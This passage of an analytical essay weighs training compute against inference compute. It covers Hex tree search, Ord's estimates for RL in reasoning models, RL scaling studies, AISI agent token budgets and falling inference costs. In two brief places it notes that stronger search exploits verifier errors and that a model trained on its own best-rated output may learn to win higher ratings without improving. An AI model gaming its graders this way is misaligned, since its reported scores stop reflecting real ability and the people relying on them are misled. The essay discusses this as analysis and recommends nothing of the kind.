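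### Reasons for and against transfer

The simplest argument for transfer is that the curves look alike, but their shape alone is weak evidence that language models reason in a way that resembles tree search. In Hex, as on AIME, performance rises roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of training or test-time compute, at least over part of the range. Quite different processes can produce such a line. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt ranges from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1, with equal numbers of problems in each tenfold range. With a perfect checker, every tenfold increase in attempts then solves roughly another quarter of the problems. This gives nearly a straight line, even though the model only makes independent guesses.

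A better argument is that developers can train a model on the results of its own search, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. Snell and colleagues proposed doing the same with language models. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes o1 as combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo. If this method works, training compute and thinking time are partly interchangeable for the same reason as in Hex.

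Board games, however, have three advantages that most language tasks lack. The first is an exact simulator, since a chess program can compute which position follows from a move. A language model that plans a negotiation has to predict how the other side will respond, and its errors can accumulate as it plans for longer. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where the next state is the text of the proof so far. A model that never learned a date also can't work it out by thinking longer, so Villalobos and Atkinson excluded tasks that depend on specific knowledge from their estimates.

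The second advantage of board games is that the result is certain. The rules of Hex decide who has won, but a verifier for written solutions can be wrong, and a stronger search is better at finding wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the experiments by Snell and colleagues, more compute made search results worse on easy problems. Some of the chosen solutions ended in repetitive, useless steps, and others were only one or two steps long. The most thorough method, which looked several steps ahead, generally did worst for the same compute.

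OpenAI's results from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, show how much reliable checking can raise a model's score. A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. Submitting a random selection of its programs would have scored 156. With the limit raised to 10,000, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, and needed no method for choosing among its programs because the official grader checked them all.

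The third advantage is a short list of legal moves. A chess player has about 35, while a language model chooses each token from tens of thousands. Two tokens allow more than a hundred million combinations, and most differences between them don't matter. To avoid this problem, Snell and colleagues searched over whole steps of a solution and considered only a few that the model generated. The search can therefore miss any idea the model is unlikely to produce. o1 instead writes one long chain of thought, in which it can detect a mistake and try another approach. This avoids the list of moves, but it also makes measurements of tree search in Hex a poor guide to how much each extra token should help.

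### Gwern's reading of Jones

In January 2025 the independent writer Gwern Branwen drew a different lesson from Jones's curves. Search improves play at once, but the gain soon levels off, and further improvement requires a better network to guide the search. Gwern therefore expected models like o1 to be used mainly to produce training data for their successors. Whenever o1 found a correct answer after many failed attempts, OpenAI could remove those attempts and train the next model on the clean solution. Companies might keep their most expensive models private and sell cheaper ones that had learned from them, much as a fully trained AlphaZero network plays well with little search.

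Gwern also thought Jones was a better guide than Snell and colleagues, who compared fixed models and looked mainly at average problems. Small models given many attempts do well on problems already within their reach, but extra attempts brought little progress on the hardest fifth of the problems Snell and colleagues tested, and the hardest problems may be the most valuable.

The Hex evidence is less one-sided, because the gain from training also levels off near perfect play. In the analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson, larger networks alone levelled off about 500 points below perfect play, and only more search improved play further. Gwern's loop also depends on knowing which answers are correct. In Hex the rules determine who won each game, and in mathematics a known answer or a formal proof can show whether a solution is correct. Essays and business plans have no such check, so a model trained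 on its own best-rated work may learn to earn higher ratings without getting better.

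## Language models measured, 2025 to 2026

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) estimated that for reasoning models, ten times the reinforcement learning (RL) replaces only about three times the thinking per answer, whereas in Hex, ten times the training replaced about 15 times the search.

### Two slopes from unlabelled charts

Ord started with OpenAI's two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam. The unlabelled compute axes both cover a factor of almost exactly 100. Over that range, more thinking raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while more RL raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. The RL line is about half as steep, so RL needs about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain. By this rule, 100 times the thinking compute gives the same gain as 10,000 times the RL compute.

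A chart from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, covers a wider range. Accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26 to 88 percent as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

To compare these slopes with those in board games, we can treat each exam problem as an opponent and the model's accuracy as its expected score. Elo's formula then converts accuracy into rating points.

| What increased | Accuracy | Growth in compute | Points per tenfold |
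|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, o1 | 20% → 80% | 100× | 241 |
| RL, o1 | 33% → 66% | 100× | 119 |
| RL, o1 and o3 | 26% → 88% | 10,000× | 132 |

The formula used for training and search in board games, 10^(a/b), gives 10^(119/241), or about 3.1, from the o1 charts. With the o3 slope it gives 3.5. (The 241 points for thinking nearly equal the historical slope for chess hardware, but that is a coincidence. The figure depends on how much the exam's problems differ in difficulty.)

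Going from 20 to 80 percent takes between 4,300 and 11,000 times the RL compute, depending on the chart and on whether we count percentage points or rating points. Ord's factor of 10,000 is at the high end of this range.

The slope for thinking has broader support than the slope for RL. Ord found a similar rise in scores, from 20 to 80 percent with 100 times the thinking, in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on AIME and in several OpenAI models on a set of visual puzzles, though some models level off earlier. For RL he had only OpenAI's two charts. He also found that o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score. o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1, which fits the rule. o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5, but Ord inferred GPT-5's tenfold increase in RL from the rule itself, so that comparison can't confirm the rule.

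### Why the exchange rate is lower than in Hex

Jones counted all of an agent's training compute, while Ord counts only the RL stage and leaves out pre-training. Because RL began as a tiny part of the total, Ord suggests that the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 might have raised total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. If so, 9 percent more training compute would have let OpenAI use two thirds fewer tokens in every answer.

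The next table converts Ord's rule to total training compute. The last column shows how many orders of magnitude of thinking are replaced by one order of magnitude of total training. In Hex, this ratio was 1.18.

| RL compute before a tenfold increase, relative to pre-training | Growth in total training compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09× | 13.5 |
| 10% | 1.8× | 1.9 |
| 100% | 5.5× | 0.68 |
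| 1,000% | 9.2× | 0.52 |

The first tenfold increases in RL compute were therefore more efficient than extra training in Hex. The ratio falls below the Hex figure once RL compute starts above about 22 percent of pre-training compute. Ord thought xAI was well past that point by July 2025, when a company chart suggested that Grok 4 had used as much compute for RL as for pre-training. The chart had no numbers, so this is uncertain too.

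Reinforcement learning (RL) also changes how long a model thinks. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* splits a reasoning model's improvement over an ordinary model into the gain at the same answer length and the further gain from longer answers. Longer answers accounted for 28 of the 34 percentage points gained on one test, 15 of 24 on another and 45 of 49 on a third. In one of his examples, the reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens. A company pays for RL once and for the longer answers every time someone uses the model.

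If o1's answers grew longer during training, some of the 119 points gained per tenfold increase in RL compute came from extra thinking, and the true exchange rate is lower than 3. Jones avoided this problem by fixing the search at 64 nodes while varying training compute.

Longer answers could also explain why the RL line is half as steep. During the training of DeepSeek's R1, another early reasoning model, the average answer grew roughly in a straight line, from about 500 to 9,000 tokens. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps n, the total compute C grows as n², so

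log(n) = log(C) / 2

With 100 times the compute, the model gets only 10 times as many steps. If accuracy rises by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in steps, its slope against compute is half what it would be if answers stayed the same length. This explanation came from a discussion between Ord and a reader of his essay. It suggests that developers could get a steeper slope by limiting answer length during training.

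Ord had originally proposed a different cause. In pre-training, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts, but in RL it may get a single "right" or "wrong" after thousands of tokens. He estimated that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training. The reader objected that a constant disadvantage shifts a line on a logarithmic chart to the right without making it flatter. Ord accepted that his explanation didn't quite fit the shape of the data. An AlphaZero-style agent gets feedback much more often than a language model in RL, because every search gives its network a training target for the position searched.

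Another reader thought the exchange rate overlooked the purpose of RL, which is to raise the level at which more thinking stops helping. If Ord's rule held without limit, a version of Grok 4 with a ten-thousandth of the RL could match the finished model by thinking 100 times longer. Ord answered that he had already acknowledged that RL makes long chains of thought useful, and that someone still has to pay for them. But the objection does limit his rule, which applies only to scores that the less trained model can reach. Jones's agents had the same limit in principle, but their search could make up for a good deal of missing training.

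### Is 100 times the training worth 1,000 times the inference?

Ord compared RL with pre-training, where each generation of GPT models up to GPT-4 had used about 100 times the compute of the last. He wrote that Jones and Epoch AI both estimate that matching 100 times the training takes roughly 1,000 times the inference. Applying his own rule to that figure, he concluded that a gain equal to one GPT generation would take about 1,000,000 times the RL compute.

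Jones's exchange rate gives a lower figure, 225 times, but the 1,000 is in the middle of Epoch AI's range. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 takes 10 to 100 times the compute per answer, so cutting it by a factor of 100 would take 100 to 10,000 times. But they did not claim that most techniques can save that much training compute. Even in Hex, their trade covered only 1.6 orders of magnitude in training compute and 1.6 in thinking compute.

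| Source for the trade between training and inference | Inference to match 100× training | RL by Ord's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 100× | 10,000× |
| Jones | 225× | 51,000× |
| Ord | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
| Epoch AI, high end | 10,000× | 100,000,000× |

Ord's rule squares the inference figure, so replacing 1,000 with 225 makes the final estimate about 20 times smaller. The increase in training compute would still be uneconomic. Grok 4 was trained on 200,000 GPUs, and Ord calculated that a millionfold increase would mean replacing each GPU with five data centres of the same size and using five years of the world's electricity. Jones's figure would mean replacing each GPU with a quarter of such a data centre and using about three months of the world's electricity.

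Ord uses the Hex result as evidence about pre-training, but Jones's agents had no pre-training. They learned entirely from games against themselves, which is a form of RL. The Hex result is therefore at least as good evidence about the RL stage, where it conflicts with what Ord found in OpenAI's charts.

### Controlled studies of reinforcement learning

Outside the large AI companies, researchers can train models themselves and record exactly how much compute they use. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted S-curves to such runs:

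R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is its starting value and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If R₀ is 0 and A is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula for a player with compute C against an opponent with compute C_mid. A ceiling below 1 means some problems remain unsolved however long the training lasts.

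Khatri and colleagues tested the model every 100 training steps on 1,000 problems held out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They found S-curves more stable than the power laws researchers use for pre-training. The test problems were the same kind as the training problems, so the curves don't show how well the gains carry over to other work.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024 and since extended, reports that the experiments behind this work used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. It also reports that a larger model, which uses only part of its network for each token, overtook a model with 8 billion parameters after one sixth of the RL compute. The gain from RL thus depends heavily on the starting model, so it is hard to give a single exchange rate between pre-training and RL.

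Other researchers fit a straight line against the logarithm of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this line with an S-curve and found that both fit the training data almost perfectly, because most runs end long before the S-curve flattens. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics and less so in coding and planning.

Doubling the compute does little to distinguish the two laws. In this invented example, the model starts at zero, has a ceiling of 80 percent and follows an S-curve with B = 1. The straight line goes through the first three points.

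| Compute, relative to C_mid | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% |
| 6 | 69% | 73% |
| 27 | 77% | 100% |

The forecasts differ by four percentage points at twice the compute of the last fitted point, and by 23 points at nine times. Ord's rule extends a straight line over four orders of magnitude. The o3 chart shows accuracy still rising over such a range, but only on one exam and across two different models.

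Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) challenges Ord's estimate with results from Khatri and colleagues, whose improved training recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used RL method, on comparable tests. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the training cost, so the slopes of o1 and o3 may be poor guides to later models. If better methods doubled the RL slope and left the slope for thinking unchanged, ten times the RL would replace about ten times the thinking. Matching the Hex ratio would take an RL slope about 2.4 times as steep as o1's. But Epoch AI notes that Khatri and colleagues' experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3, so the comparison isn't direct.

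### Scores against token budgets

Since late 2025, the best data on thinking time have come from tests of AI agents, which work on a task over many steps and can use millions of tokens. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had previously found that larger token budgets rarely changed the results of its cybersecurity tests. Earlier models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and soon stopped making progress. From November 2025, AISI found that new models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

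AISI then ran its tests at a range of budgets. It expressed the results as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model can complete about half the time. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had a horizon of about two hours. With 50 million they reached 14 hours, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. Twenty times the tokens therefore bought a horizon seven times as long, or

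horizon ∝ tokens^0.65

Two points can't show whether the curve bends between them. But newer models gained more from larger token budgets than older ones did, so their curves are steeper. The horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and every 40 to 50 days with 50 million.

Newer models also needed fewer tokens for the same tasks. A sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, so if the trend is steady, a lab that uses 20 times the tokens today gets results that a newer model will match at the smaller token budget in about six to eight months.

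The horizon grew quickly even with a fixed token budget, which suggests that recent progress doesn't come mostly from longer thinking. This evidence isn't conclusive, because newer models may use more compute per token and the results cover only cybersecurity.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, suggests that older models levelled off so early because they gained nothing from thinking for longer than they ever had during RL. For example, a model that never used more than 100,000 tokens on a problem in training would not improve beyond that length. Tillman believes that o1 and R1 behaved this way, and that companies learned to get past the limit only within the last year, perhaps only in some fields. He calls the ability to keep improving past the training length "compute extrapolation", and measures it by its ceiling and slope. The ceiling is the multiple of the training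 length at which improvement stops. The slope is the gain beyond the training length divided by the gain the earlier curve predicts, so a model that gains 6 points where the curve predicts 10 has a slope of 0.6.

Jones's Hex agents could already do something similar. They trained with 64 nodes per move and played better with up to 512, although their search came from an outside program rather than from learning.

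The amount of text a model can take in at once may also limit very long chains of thought. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, can take in about a million tokens before it has to replace earlier text with a summary. Ord guesses that the curves bend at that point and continue with a slightly lower slope, and notes that most published curves stop before it. AISI's budgets go far beyond a million tokens, but a tester can also divide a budget among parallel attempts, so AISI's results don't test the guess directly.

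METR (2026), which measures the time horizons of AI models, proposes describing every agent by a function s(x), the score it reaches with expenditure x. If s(x) is nearly flat, testers can report one score at any reasonable budget, but if it rises steeply, they need a measure that includes the expenditure.

### Tokens for models, time for people

METR's function also applies to people. In a 2026 essay, Ord asked whether a model benefits as much from ten times the tokens as a person does from ten times the time.

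On the time-horizon scale, people have an exponent of 1 by definition, because a task with twice the horizon takes a person twice as long. For the best models in AISI's tests, the exponent is about 0.65, so ten times the tokens made the horizon 4.5 times as long. If the price per token stayed the same, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens therefore made the models about 2.9 times as expensive relative to a human expert.

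Ord's question is slightly different. The horizon compares people on short tasks with people on long ones, so it doesn't show how much one person would improve with ten times as long on the same task. A person who lacks the necessary skill may not improve at all. A comparison at equal difficulty would need data on how people's scores change with the time they spend on a task, which METR's framework allows for.

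Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* uses the same scale to argue that much of the growth in token use is harmless. A model given a task twice as long will write about twice as much, just as a person would work twice as long, so its cost relative to human labour stays constant and the gain can be repeated. Redwood counts only a rise in that relative cost as inference scaling, because such a rise can't continue once the model costs more than a person.

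Redwood expects each model to start with an exponent near 1 and then level off. On tasks where checking is easy, it thinks eight times the compute might still double the horizon, an exponent of 1/3. AISI's 0.65 lies between these values. However, Redwood drew its curves from invented data, and its view that models in 2025 mostly improved without a higher relative cost is a judgement. Ord had asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether the cost of running agents grows faster than their time horizons, and the answer would decide whether Redwood's view is right.

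### How long the extra cost lasts

A company can spread the fixed cost of training over more users, but the cost of thinking grows with every user and question. Ord argues that a shift from training to thinking therefore weakens the business case for further scaling. In the discussion of his essay, he noted that many people pay about a dollar a day for AI. If improving by one GPT generation took 1,000 times as much inference, they would have to pay about $1,000 a day.

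Epoch AI replied that the cost of achieving a given result falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and attributes this to smaller models that learn from larger ones, more concise reasoning and cheaper hardware.

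At that rate, a thousandfold increase in cost would disappear in three to just over four years, and an increase by Jones's factor of 225 in two and a half to three and a half years. Epoch AI warns that the trend may slow because very small models may never become good agents. It also warns that models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the largest set of prices for running benchmarks to date. They found that the price of reaching a given score had fallen very fast in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. However, much of the progress on difficult benchmarks required more expensive models, so the best available results may become more expensive even as the price of a given score falls.

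*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a forum post, raises the possibility that a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query can't. For at least a few customers, a small gain in accuracy would then be worth paying a thousand times more.

### One gain at three prices

Suppose a model took 10^25 operations to pre-train, roughly Ord's figure for current models, plus another 1 percent of that for RL. Suppose also that all the answers it will ever give take another 10^25, for a total of about 2 × 10^25. Its developer wants to raise its score on a test like AIME from 20 to 80 percent.

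| Method | Increase | Total compute afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Longer thinking | 100× | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| RL, with the slopes in OpenAI's charts | 4,300× to 11,000× | 4.5 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27 |
| RL, with twice those slopes | 66× to 105× | about 3 × 10^25 |
| Pre-training | 10× to 100× | 1.3 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27 |

The factor for thinking has the best support because it appears in several models, but a model that levels off at 70 percent will never reach the target by thinking longer. The first RL estimate relies on charts without numbers and on a straight-line trend that may level off. The second assumes that a slope measured in much smaller experiments holds for large models, and it lowers the total by a factor of at least 15.

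The pre-training estimate is the least direct. It uses Epoch AI's range in reverse; the increase would be about 50-fold using Jones's exchange rate. It also assumes that model size grows with the square root of training compute, so a model with 100 times the pre-training compute needs ten times as much compute for every token. Nobody has shown that pre-training alone would raise a score on this kind of test by that much.

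The ranking also depends on how much people use the model. With a tenth of the use, longer thinking brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, less than pre-training at Jones's rate or RL at OpenAI's slopes. With ten times the use, the total is 10^28 operations, about 8 times as much as pre-training at Jones's rate and 8 to 19 times as much as RL at OpenAI's slopes. But if RL also makes every answer 30 times longer, the answers alone take 3 × 10^27 operations.
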